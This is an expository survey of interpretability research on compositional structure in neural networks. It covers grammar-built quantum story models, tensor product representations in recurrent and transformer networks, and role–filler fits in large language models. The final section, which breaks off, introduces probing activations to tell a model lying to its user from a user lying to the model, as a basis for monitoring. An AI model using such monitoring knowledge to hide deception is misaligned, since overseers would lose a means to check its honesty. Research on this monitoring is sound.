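Tull and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation that such models allow. One, which they call a no-influence argument, shows that one part of a model cannot affect another because no path of wires leads from the first to the second. If we add "Charlie walks south" to the story of Alice and Bob, and Charlie never interacts with either of them, Charlie cannot affect the answer. But this argument cannot show that Alice's old direction has no effect on Bob, because both their wires pass through the "follows" box. Only the box's learned numbers could rule out that effect.

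Diagram surgery replaces part of a diagram and keeps the rest. It generalises interventions. For example, we can swap "walks north" for "walks south" on Bob's wire. Alice and Bob should then both head south, and the answer should still be yes.

A rewrite explanation uses equations between pieces of diagram. Take the story "Bob walks north. Alice follows Bob. Bob turns around. Bob turns around." and the question of whether Alice and Bob are going in the same direction. Turning around twice is the same as doing nothing, so we can delete the last two sentences. After "Alice follows Bob", the two are going in the same direction, so the answer is yes. This explains the answer in ordinary terms, and it guarantees the answer if the trained boxes satisfy both rules. If they satisfy the rules only approximately, we need to know how the errors build up.

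Duneau and colleagues imposed some equations in advance. They defined "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" and then "turns around". In their model with four directions, "turns around" is two left turns, and "turns right" reverses "turns left". These equations hold whatever the model learns, so they are not evidence that it has learned what the words mean.

### Who is following whom

Duneau and colleagues trained one model on stories with two directions and another on stories with four. Every story had at most eight characters, and every question asked whether two of them were going in the same direction. The two-direction model learned from fewer than 400 stories. An ordinary computer simulated the quantum circuits during training. This is practical for small stories, but the computation required grows exponentially as stories get larger.

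The two-direction model answered every question correctly in simulated stories of up to 20 characters. The researchers then ran it on H1-1, a Quantinuum quantum computer with 20 trapped-ion qubits. They tested 240 stories with 9 to 20 characters and 129 with 21 to 30, running each circuit 50 times. Accuracy did not drop significantly as the number of characters grew, but there were few stories of each size and the margins of error were wide.

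Building a model from grammar did not ensure this result. When the researchers repeated the training on five different splits of the data, all five selected models were perfect on small stories, but one did worse on larger ones.

Two conventional neural networks (a transformer and an LSTM) and GPT-4 scored close to chance on the larger stories. Duneau and colleagues say that a direct comparison would be unfair. The transformer and LSTM had to learn 30 names, had no built-in equations and were trained on very little data by the usual standards. GPT-4 was tested in April 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

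The researchers then inspected the learned boxes. A single qubit's state corresponds to a point on or inside a sphere, so they could plot what each box did. In the two-direction model, north and south lay near opposite poles, and "turns around" was close to a half-turn. "Follows" moved the follower towards the other person's pole, more or less regardless of where the follower had started.

| Rule | Two directions | Four directions |
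|---|---|---|
| Turning around takes north to south | Roughly holds | Roughly holds |
| Following someone twice is the same as following them once | Roughly holds | Roughly holds |
| Four left turns cancel out | Not applicable | Roughly holds |
| A left turn takes north to west | Not applicable | Fails |
| "Bob turns left. Alice follows Bob." = "Alice follows Bob. Alice turns left. Bob turns left." | Not applicable | Fails |

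The half-turn in the two-direction model is off by about 6 degrees. After 15 turns in a row the error reaches about 90 degrees, which leaves the state halfway between north and south, and 30 turns have roughly the effect of a single turn. In practice the error rarely gets that large, because "follows" pushes the state back to the nearest pole. So a later part can remove the errors of earlier ones as well as amplify them.

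The four-direction model was right more than 80% of the time, including on stories larger than any in its training data. But it had merged north with west and south with east, so it was in effect working with two directions. One qubit per person cannot represent four distinct directions, and the researchers' perfect hand-built version uses two. The model could score well without learning the rules because few stories ended with the two people at right angles.

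Adding a sentence to the end of each story confirmed this diagnosis. An extra left or right turn, which often put the two people at right angles, lowered the model's accuracy. An extra sentence with "follows" or "goes in the opposite direction of" raised it to 100%.

### Is Andrew in the park, or is somebody?

Duneau's 2025 experiments use stories in which people move between rooms and pick up or put down objects. The questions have the form "Is Andrew in the park?" Some boxes now have a hole for another box. In "Andrew moved to the park", the box for "moved" goes inside the box for "to", and the combined box acts on the wires for Andrew and the park.

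Duneau built the same diagrams with two kinds of box, quantum circuits and small neural networks, and tested both on four aspects of generalisation. Productivity is coping with longer stories, substitutivity is coping with synonyms, and systematicity is coping with new combinations of familiar words. For these three, the score is

(1 − 2·max(0, A − B)) · A

where A is the accuracy on the basic stories and B is the accuracy on the harder ones. A model with 95% on the basic stories and 75% on the harder ones would score 0.57.

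The quantum and neural models both got 90–97% of the training stories and 70–80% of the test stories right on productivity and substitutivity. They scored about 0.52 for productivity and 0.65 for substitutivity. On systematicity, the quantum models scored above 0.6 and the neural models scored at most 0.5.

The fourth test, overgeneralisation, checks whether the model follows the general rule or memorises the exceptions when some training stories have the wrong answer. The quantum model mostly followed the rule with up to 30% of the answers wrong, while the neural model overfitted even without wrong answers. The experiments are small and the neural models needed much more tuning, so the results are weak evidence for any general advantage of quantum circuits, but they show that two models with the same wiring can generalise differently.

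To find out why longer stories caused problems, Duneau compared fragments of diagrams in the quantum model. "Andrew moves to the kitchen. Andrew moves to the park." should have the same effect on the answer as "Andrew moves to the park", since only the last location matters. Their overlap was only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. This is expected because most of the boxes are reversible operations, which cannot erase earlier information. The order in which Andrew and Clara arrive at the park also mattered, though it shouldn't have.

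Duneau concludes that the model had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" When another person had been to the park, the model tended to answer wrongly, usually with a false yes. Longer stories contain more such visits. The labels were also misleading because most of the boxes for verbs such as "moved" did almost nothing on their own, so the box for "to" must represent the movement.

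Comparing fragments does not require plotting single qubits, so it should suit larger models better than the earlier method. Duneau accepts that this comparison gives a shallower understanding of each box.

### Small models and supplied grammar

The main objection to this approach is that it takes a lot of human work and produces models that can do very little. The 2025 stories use eight people, eight places and four objects, and Duneau built the diagrams by hand from a parser's output. Duneau also grants that English as a whole is probably not compositional, and chose a fragment that avoids the difficult cases. Transformers trained to keep most of their weights at zero don't need such a grammar, but researchers must then work out what their parts mean.

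Tull and colleagues reply with an argument from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. For decisions about bail, loans or hiring, Rudin holds that people should use models they can understand directly, because post-hoc explanations of opaque models are often unreliable. The cost in accuracy may also be small. One of Rudin's examples is an alternative to COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether people will reoffend. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds:

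- the person is male and aged 18–20
- the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, this list performs as well as COMPAS. Anyone can see that the list uses age and sex, and can object to that.

The argument is strong where the inputs are already a few meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences, but weaker for language. Rudin's list performs as well as the system it would replace, but the DisCoCirc models have not yet been shown to handle ordinary text. Tull and colleagues describe learning such structure from data as a difficult problem and leave it to future work.

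## Recurrent networks that copy lists: roles, fillers and substitution

An ordinary trained network doesn't come with a diagram that labels its parts. If it can copy a list, its activations must somehow record the order of the elements, but nobody specified how. Philosophers were arguing about whether networks could represent structure at all long before anyone looked for it in trained networks.

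In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs symbols made of parts. Part of their evidence was that some abilities occur together. For example, no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". We would expect this if the two sentences share their parts, but it would be hard to explain if people learned sentences one at a time, like entries in a phrase book.

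Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape. Because the expression "A and B" contains "A", one rule (copy the first part) works for every expression of that form. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts matching those of its label, and the network would run the same way with any other labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn required that the parts of a symbol cause the behaviour, not merely that an observer can name them. They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but held that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the machinery that runs them.

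Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a way to store a structure in a vector without giving each element its own position. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Two digits in one small table

A tensor product representation (TPR) describes a structure as fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. Each filler and each role has its own vector, or list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector to get a table. Adding the tables for all the filler-role pairs gives the representation of the whole structure.

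Take the list [5, 4]. Let the filler 5 be (2, 1) and the filler 4 be (0, 3), and let the role "first" be (1, 0) and the role "second" be (1, 1).

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bound to "first" | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 bound to "second" | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Sum, representing [5, 4] | (2, 0) | (4, 3) |

The same procedure gives [4, 5] the rows (2, 2) and (4, 1). If we had added the two fillers without roles, the sum would have been (2, 4) for both lists.

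Recovering a filler is called unbinding. To find what is in first place, we need a vector that gives 1 when multiplied with "first" and 0 when multiplied with "second". The vector (1, −1) does this, because 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Multiplying it with each row of the table for [5, 4] gives 2 − 0 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is (2, 1), the filler 5. For second place the vector is (0, 1), and the result is (0, 3), the filler 4.

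Exact unbinding works only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If "second" were (2, 0), which is twice "first", no vector could have a dot product of 1 with one role and 0 with the other. Six linearly independent role vectors must each have at least six numbers.

A TPR also constrains how the representations of different lists relate to each other. In our example, the tables for [5, 4] and [4, 5] add up to a table with rows (4, 2) and (8, 4), and the tables for [5, 5] and [4, 4] add up to the same table. A network could easily break this rule, so the proposal that a network uses a TPR can turn out to be false.

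In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991), Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the constituents of such a vector have no causal role. Anyone who writes "5, 4" on paper also writes the mark "5", but the vector (2, 1) does not appear in any row or column of the table with rows (2, 0) and (4, 3). We can calculate it from the table, but we can also calculate many things that play no part in what happens next.

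McLaughlin continued the argument in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997), which replied only in part to a later sixty-seven-page paper by Smolensky. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (published online in 2022), sided with Smolensky, arguing that tensor products can account for systematic representation without implementing a classical symbol system.

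All this work concerned vectors designed by a theorist. In 1990, Smolensky doubted that the learning methods of the time could teach a network to represent language, but added that if they did, someone would still have to explain how the representation worked.

### Replacing the encoder

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, looked for TPRs in recurrent networks not designed to contain them. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed-length vector after each item. The researchers used pairs of these networks, in which an encoder read a list of digits and ended with a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder was trained to reproduce the list from that vector alone. They generated 50,000 different lists of one to six digits, used 40,000 for training, and kept 5,000 for the final test.

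To test whether the 60 numbers are a TPR, the researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a guess about what counts as a position. They then train a second model, the decomposition network, to imitate the encoder's vectors with the formula

M(flatten(Σ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ))

where fᵢ is the vector for the i-th digit, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication from the worked example. "Flatten" writes the rows of the table one after another, and M is a matrix that turns the result into 60 numbers. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors and M to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the encoder's. It never involves the decoder.

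Finally, they remove the encoder and give the formula's vector to the original decoder without retraining anything. The substitution accuracy is the share of test lists that the decoder then writes out correctly from start to finish.

McCoy and colleagues compared six role schemes on three kinds of network. The first read the list from left to right, the second had two halves that read it in opposite directions, and the third combined the digits in pairs, following a tree that a fixed rule built for each list. Each figure below is an average over five networks trained from different random starting weights.

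| Role scheme | Role of 2 in the list 5, 2, 4 | One-directional | Two-directional | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Right-to-left | second from the end | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Two-sided | second, and second from the end | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Neighbours | between 5 and 4 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Tree position | left branch of the right branch | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
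| Bag of words | present | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Two-sided roles fit the one-directional network almost perfectly, and left-to-right roles fit it nearly as well. Distance from the end of the list therefore matters, but much less than distance from the start. Tree positions are the only roles that fit the tree network.

None of the role schemes tested fits the two-directional network. With its own encoder, it copied only 83% of lists correctly, while the other two networks copied at least 99%. We can't tell from its low substitution accuracy whether it uses roles that nobody tried, uses a structure other than a TPR, or never learned a reliable way to store order.

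A high accuracy is less impressive when the formula has more freedom, and the matrix M gives it a lot. McCoy and colleagues repeated the fit without M on a network that reversed lists, and the accuracy never rose above 0.001, compared with 0.99 for the best fit with M. So the claim is that the network's numbers are a TPR mixed by a fixed matrix, not a TPR itself, though a decoder could easily undo the mixing.

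With M in place, the multiplication may matter very little. The researchers used vectors of 20 numbers for both digits and roles, which is enough to keep ten digits and six positions independent. M can then send each of the 60 combinations of digit and position (such as a 5 in first place) to any vector. The formula becomes a table of 60 arbitrary vectors, and to represent a list we look up its entries and add them.

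That would still be a discovery. There are more than 1.1 million possible lists of up to six digits, while even the 21 two-sided roles allow only 210 entries, one for each digit in each role. There was no obvious reason to expect that an encoder with many nonlinear steps would produce vectors that can be predicted by adding entries from such a small set. But the result is evidence that the vectors are sums, and much weaker evidence that the network combines a reusable "5" with a reusable "first".

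It also doesn't single out the tensor product as the way of combining roles and fillers. For the reversing network, McCoy and colleagues also tried multiplying each filler vector by its role vector element by element, using vectors of 60 numbers. This also reached 0.99, with about 4,600 adjustable parameters instead of 24,000, so a preference for shorter descriptions would favor it over the tensor product.

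### The decoder and the task

An encoder learns together with its decoder, so McCoy and colleagues tried all nine combinations of the three encoders and three decoders. The decoder had more influence than the encoder on which role scheme fit best. When a one-directional encoder had a tree decoder, tree positions scored 0.88 and no other scheme passed 0.11. When a tree encoder had a one-directional decoder, two-sided roles scored 0.87 and tree positions 0.53. The way an encoder reads its input is therefore a poor predictor of how its final vector is structured. Some of this pattern may come from the test, which scores each scheme using the decoder's output, so errors in anything the decoder ignores don't lower the score.

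Which roles fit best also depended on the task. In one-directional networks that reversed their lists, right-to-left roles scored 0.99 and left-to-right roles scored 0.06. When the network had to interleave digits from the two ends of the list, neither scheme scored above 0.27, but two-sided roles scored 0.99.

A network that sorts digits into ascending order needs to know which digits are present and how many of each, but not where they were. On the one-directional sorting network, all six schemes had accuracies between 0.88 and 0.92. The bag of words, which has no positions, did as well as tree positions. Someone who had tried only tree positions might have concluded from their accuracy of 0.89 that the network represents trees.

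A richer scheme can reproduce a poorer one by giving several roles the same vector, so a high score shows that the formula contains what the decoder needs, but not that the network contains everything in the formula. To find that out, researchers would have to simplify the formula until the accuracy fell.

### Sentences and bags of words

McCoy and colleagues then studied four published models that convert English sentences into vectors. InferSent and SPINN were trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and a Stanford model to rate film reviews. These models have no decoder to reproduce the sentence, so the researchers trained simple classifiers on the original vectors and counted how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the imitation vectors.

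The bag of words did about as well as any other scheme on rating reviews, spotting paraphrases and scoring similarity. Schemes that encode structure did better for some models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. SPINN's classifier gave the same answer after the substitution as before it 76% of the time with tree positions and 58% with a bag of words. The gap was smaller for InferSent, at 77% against 71%, and no scheme worked for Skip-thought.

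A second test used sentence arithmetic. If a model stores words by their position from the left, then "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both leave only "now" in third place. The equation fails if the model stores words by their position from the right. McCoy and colleagues built many such equations, each true under only some schemes. The equations that a bag of words predicts held least well in all four models, so the models recorded some structure. On ordinary tasks, information about which words were present seems to have outweighed that structure.

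The sorting network suggests why, since training does little to make a model store word order if the task rarely depends on it. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model that ignored word order did well on one of these tasks. All four models predate today's language models, so the results don't apply to the newer models.

### Letting a network find the roles

To use the decomposition network, someone has to guess the roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, removed that step with a model called ROLE, which assigns each input element a weighted mixture of 50 available roles. A penalty pushes the model towards a single role per element. The fitting otherwise works as before.

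Soulos and colleagues tried ROLE on SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network must turn into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left, turn left, jump. A recurrent network that encoded each command as a vector of 100 numbers carried out 98.5% of unseen commands correctly. ROLE's approximation of that vector reached a substitution accuracy of 94.8%, or 92.4% when each word had exactly one role. The best hand-designed scheme, based on neighbouring words, reached 44%, and the others reached at most 11%. If they had tried only the hand-designed schemes, they might have concluded that the network had no compositional structure.

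ROLE labels its roles only with numbers, so the researchers worked out by hand what each one represents. ROLE used only 16 of the 50 available roles, and the researchers wrote 47 rules for when each one appears. These rules predict every role correctly in 98.7% of commands. Role 30 is assigned only to the word "and". Role 17 appears in every command that contains "after" and in no others, so a decoder could use it to tell that the second half of the command should be carried out first.

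Other roles are harder to name. Role 46 goes to the last word of the part following "after", but in a short command such as "jump left" it goes to "jump". Each rule is easy to state, but together they don't form a grammar that a person would recognise. Soulos and colleagues suggest that this could explain why such networks fail on commands unlike those in their training data, but they did not test the idea.

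Soulos and colleagues tested whether the parts of the vector that represent individual words affect the output. In our small example, we can turn [5, 4] into [5, 5] by subtracting the table for "4 in second place" and adding the table for "5 in second place". They made the same kind of edit, which they call constituent surgery, to the network's own vectors. They took the vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the part for "opposite" and added the part for "around". The decoder then produced the actions for "jump around left", which are to turn left and jump repeatedly. They also replaced five words one by one in "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", and the output changed as predicted each time. Accuracy stayed high over long series of edits.

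The researchers only swapped words of the same grammatical type, and they left "and" and "after" alone because changing them alters many roles at once. The edits therefore didn't test the most interesting part of their interpretation, that the decoder uses roles 30 and 17 to arrange the two halves of a command. The evidence for that part is where those roles occur.

### Four kinds of network and 26 letters

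In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) extended the method, now called DISCOVER, well beyond recurrent networks. They also applied it to large language models, but their small networks give the cleaner test because we know from the task what information the vector must contain. These networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters.

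There were four types of network. The first was a recurrent network like those of 2018. The second was a multi-layer perceptron, a stack of layers that does not read the list step by step. The third was a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, which produces a separate vector for every letter. Because each of those vectors may hold only a single letter, the fourth type was a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder sees only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

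McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of type and task, and all of them performed almost perfectly. Two-sided roles gave an average substitution accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations and 0.973 in the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. Neighbour roles always did worse, although there are 729 of them and only 21 two-sided roles, so the number of adjustable parameters does not explain the success of two-sided roles. However, two-sided roles can imitate both left-to-right and right-to-left roles, and the researchers did not simplify the formulas. They say they wanted to know whether some TPR fits, and they leave open which one the network uses.

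This time they also checked whether the formula was just a table with a separate entry for each letter in each position. They fitted it without certain combinations, such as every list with C in third place, and then tested it on lists containing them. A table would have no entry for C in third place. The formula can produce the missing vector only if the network's representation of C in third place follows from how it represents C elsewhere and other letters in third place.

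The researchers compared the results with random guessing by someone who knows which letters are missing and which positions are empty, but not which letter goes where. If three letters are in positions where they never appeared in the data used to fit the formula, this guess is right one time in six, and with n such letters the chance is 1/n!. On lists with several unfamiliar combinations, DISCOVER did well above this level in eleven of the twelve cases and was sometimes almost perfect, though results varied widely between runs in some of these cases. The exception was the standard transformer that interleaved letters. The researchers also ran the test on models they had built themselves, and the models that passed were exactly those that combined letters and positions systematically.

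This is better evidence for reusable parts than anything in the 2018 experiments, but it doesn't show which operation joins them, because several other proposed ways of binding fillers to roles are special cases of the same formula.

### What happens on either side of the vector

Substitution tests the vector that passes from the encoder to the decoder. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, it checks explanatory faithfulness at one point in the computation. This tests more than the outputs, but it does not show how the encoder produces the vector or how the decoder uses it.

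The test does not examine the encoder, because its first step is to remove it. A recurrent encoder reads one digit at a time and never multiplies a filler by a role, yet it produces nearly the same vector as the formula. Soulos and colleagues say that nobody knows how the encoder's weights produce a TPR. They propose studying the vector after each word, for instance to see how the vector for "jump right" changes when the encoder reads "twice". McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

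The test keeps the original decoder but provides little evidence about how it reads the vector. A decoder for two-digit lists could store all 100 tables with their answers and look for the nearest match. Given the formula's table for [5, 4], it would answer correctly. It would also pass the surgery test, because exchanging "4 in second place" for "5 in second place" produces the table for [5, 5], which it has stored, and it would do both without unbinding anything. Such an edit gives the decoder nearly the same vector that the encoder would have produced for the edited list, so a correct answer follows from the earlier finding that the parts add up.

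The real decoders are unlikely to rely on storage alone. The one-directional and tree networks of 2018 trained on 40,000 of the 1.1 million possible lists and copied new lists almost without error, so their decoders must use some regularity in the vectors. Unbinding is one way to do that, and there may be others. Researchers would need to trace the digits through the decoder's steps to find out which one it uses.

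This weakens Fodor and McLaughlin's 1990 objection but does not refute it. Adding and subtracting a constituent's vector changes the output as if that constituent had changed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that constituents exist only in an observer's calculations. A critic could still reply that the whole vector causes the output, and that the edit only replaces one whole vector with another.

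In McCoy and colleagues' account, networks come close to symbol systems without fully becoming them. They reject both the view that the success of networks makes symbols unnecessary and Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must be implementing a symbol system exactly. The small networks offer little evidence that the match is only close rather than exact, because the fits are nearly perfect.

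Whether networks have the systematic abilities that started the dispute is a separate question. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that people do not have this kind of gap. McCoy and colleagues' own test with missing combinations does not contradict those experiments, because they withheld "C in third place" from the formula but not from the network's training. A network may learn to represent every combination in its training data in an orderly way and still have no orderly representation for a new one.

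## Role and filler structure in large language models

When a recurrent network copies a list, one vector carries the whole list from encoder to decoder, so it is clear which vector to replace. A large language model instead produces a vector at every layer for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in its input. McCoy and colleagues therefore had to guess where a model stores the structure of a sentence. They looked first at the full stop and then at all the tokens together.

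### Reading a sentence from its full stop

These models process text from left to right, so a token's vector can't depend on later tokens. The full stop's vector is therefore the first that can depend on the complete sentence. The researchers took this vector from five layers, spread from first to last, in each of seven models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b.

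A language model has no decoder that turns this one vector back into a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained decoders to do it. The decoders reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from the real vectors. They usually got more than 85% of noun lists and more than half of the sentences with varied grammar right, counting only word-for-word matches. The researchers then gave the same decoders vectors from a fitted TPR formula, which adds up filler–role products and multiplies the sum by a matrix.

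With the roles subject, verb and object, the formula scored 100% on the simple sentences. On lists, two-sided roles did about as well as the real vectors. There were only 12 two-sided roles, but they clearly outperformed the 301 roles that name the preceding word. They also outperformed grammatical roles on the varied sentences. This might have been because the decoders had to write out words in order, but two-sided roles still did better when the researchers trained new decoders to produce a parse of the sentence. The full stop seems to store a sentence mainly as a sequence of numbered words.

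On the varied sentences, the decoders were more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the real vectors, even though they had been trained on real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors hold a noisy version of a clean symbolic structure. That is plausible, but the formula receives the correct words and positions and leaves out whatever else the model keeps in the vector. The apparent noise may be information that the model uses for something else.

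The decoders are also new networks, so their success doesn't show that the language model itself ever uses the full stop in this way.

### Replacing what the model has read

For GPT-OSS-20b, the researchers dropped the extra decoder and had the language model finish the task itself. They used six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of a short Python program, and rewriting an English sentence in the passive, in the present tense, or as a yes/no question. On its own, GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passives right, and more than 96% on each of the other four tasks.

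Every prompt for a task began with the same instructions and at least one solved example, and the researchers left the vectors for those tokens unchanged. They replaced the vectors of all later input tokens at all 25 layers, using a separately fitted formula for each layer. The model then wrote its answer from the replacements.

The role scheme that performed best on all six tasks was specific to each task and treated each token's vector as a record of that token and every varying token before it. Each role combines the position of the recorded token with the position of the token whose vector records it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun", and the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb". The scheme's average accuracy was at most 2.36% below GPT-OSS's, with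 the largest gap in arithmetic.

The alternatives were a bag of words, two schemes in which each vector holds only its own token, and two-sided roles for all the tokens so far. On the language tasks, the two-sided scheme did nearly as well as the winning scheme. The winning scheme had more roles than the two-sided one on five of the six tasks (3,771 against 1,329 for the Python programs), which gave it more freedom to fit, but on syllogisms it won with fewer roles.

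The formula only adds up a contribution from each token, so it has no step that multiplies −6 by 3. The replacement therefore discards the result of any such multiplication that GPT-OSS normally does while it reads the prompt, yet accuracy hardly falls. The model must be able to do the multiplication while it writes the answer.

### Moving "clever"

Constituent surgery, which replaced words in the recurrent network's commands, can also change a word's role. For example, to move the adjective in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues subtract the formula's vector for "clever" as subject adjective and add its vector for "clever" as object adjective, leaving the prompt's text unchanged. They make the matching change in the vectors of later tokens, at every layer, because those vectors also encode "clever". GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input were "the doctor helped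 the clever lawyer", so its passive version should begin "The clever lawyer was helped".

They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and on average 90.3% had the intended effect.

| Edit | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one number with another | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Call the other function | Python | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Python | 95.0% |
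| Move an adjective | Present tense | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | Present tense | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | Present tense | 95.8% |

Moving a relative clause is a hard case, because a verb in the answer may have to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun.

Editing only the target word's vector worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for moving one. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's vector and to spread information about its position in the structure across the vectors of many tokens.

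The role "subject adjective" might only describe a position in the word order, especially since two-sided roles did nearly as well on the language tasks. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that change the word order in the same way but change the grammar differently. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. The same move in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" also takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. The first edit moves the adjective from a phrase about the subject to the object, while the second moves it from the object to a phrase about the object.

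Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on their own sentences. If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other's sentence, but 12 of the 16 mismatched combinations succeeded at most 7% of the time. The other four, all with relative clauses, succeeded 38–61% of the time, so those edits probably rely partly on word order.

### Words in unfamiliar places

All of this could work even if a model stored "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated codes. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with a small network built with a separate random code for every letter in every position. The formula imitated the network well as long as it had been fitted on all the letter-position pairs.

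So the researchers repeated the missing-combinations test they had used on the small networks, this time fitting the formula to sentences in which certain words never filled certain roles. For example, "scientist" might appear as an object but never as a subject. The formula can extend to "scientist as subject" only if the model builds that combination from reusable parts for the word and the role. The formula failed completely on unseen pairs in the network with random codes.

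It mostly succeeded on the language models. It matched the leftover words to the empty places much better than random matching did for the full-stop vectors of all seven models, except at the first layer in some cases. For GPT-OSS, it beat random matching by a wide margin on five of the six tasks.

Arithmetic was the exception. The formula scored 43% on the examples used for tuning, which contained two unseen pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The task has only a few numbers and positions, so giving every number in every position its own code would require few codes, but nobody has shown that GPT-OSS does this.

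The result for full stops depended on penalizing large filler and role vectors when fitting the formula. The penalty raised accuracy on tuning examples with five unseen pairs from 0% to 86–90% across the three models tested, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Without the penalty, the formula can give every pair its own code, and nothing in the fitting favours sharing between pairs. The penalty favours using fewer dimensions and therefore reusing them. It can't create a pattern that the network lacks, which is why the random-code network still failed.

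As with the small networks, the pairs were withheld only from the formula, so the test doesn't show how a model would handle a combination that is new to it.

### One formula behind several methods

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) generalize these findings into the TPR hypothesis that networks store information as sums of filler–role products. By contrast, the more common linear representation hypothesis treats a vector as a plain sum of concepts. Zhang and McCoy argue that one fitted formula can explain why four existing methods work.

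The first is the additive analogy, which works like the sentence arithmetic of the 2018 experiments. In a network that copies digits, the vector for 2 1 7, minus the vector for 3 1 0, plus the vector for 3 5 0, is roughly the vector for 2 5 7, as a TPR predicts.

The formula also gives us a linear probe. To find the subject of a sentence, we undo the formula's final matrix, unbind the subject role and compare the result with the vector for each word. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one matrix, which works as a probe without being trained as one. We can construct a sparse autoencoder in a similar way, with one feature for each word in each role. The formula also makes a prediction about activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. If the two prompts differ only in whether the subject is "linguist" or "actor", the difference between their activations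 should equal the difference between the codes for those two words as subjects.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on three language models and three embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. All the sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and more than 60% in the language models' full-stop vectors. Probes built from the formula largely matched trained ones. In the patching experiment, the effects of real and predicted activations correlated above 0.999 in each language model.

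These matches are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for the TPR hypothesis than they look. An unrelated code for every word in every role would produce the same analogies and the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. In the patching experiment, the prompts differed by one noun, so the formula only had to predict that noun's contribution. Its filler vectors had 128 dimensions and its role vectors had four, which is enough to give each word separate codes as subject, verb and object.

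Zhang and McCoy also note that their probes for subject and object share the same word vectors, but a formula that flexible can in effect use different vectors for each role. An exploratory experiment provides better evidence, because the formula still worked when they held out some filler–role pairs. They discuss steering, which adds a vector to make a model more likely to behave in some way, as another method that fits the hypothesis, but they did not construct steering vectors from the formula.

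### Who deceives whom

A model lying to its user involves the same concepts as a user lying to the model, but anyone who monitors a model by looking for concepts in its activations needs to tell the two apart. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is possible in the J-space, a small part of the activations.

Anthropic researchers introduced the J-space in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they find the direction in which a small change to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. The J-space contains the vectors that can be built by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. The paper describes it as a workspace for concepts that the model can report and reason with. The J-space accounts for only 6–7%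 of the variation in activations.

Dawlah and colleagues wrote 2,400 sentences per model about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted on whom, who was mentioned first and the sentence structure. They trained linear probes to predict a given person's role from the vector at the end of the sentence. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

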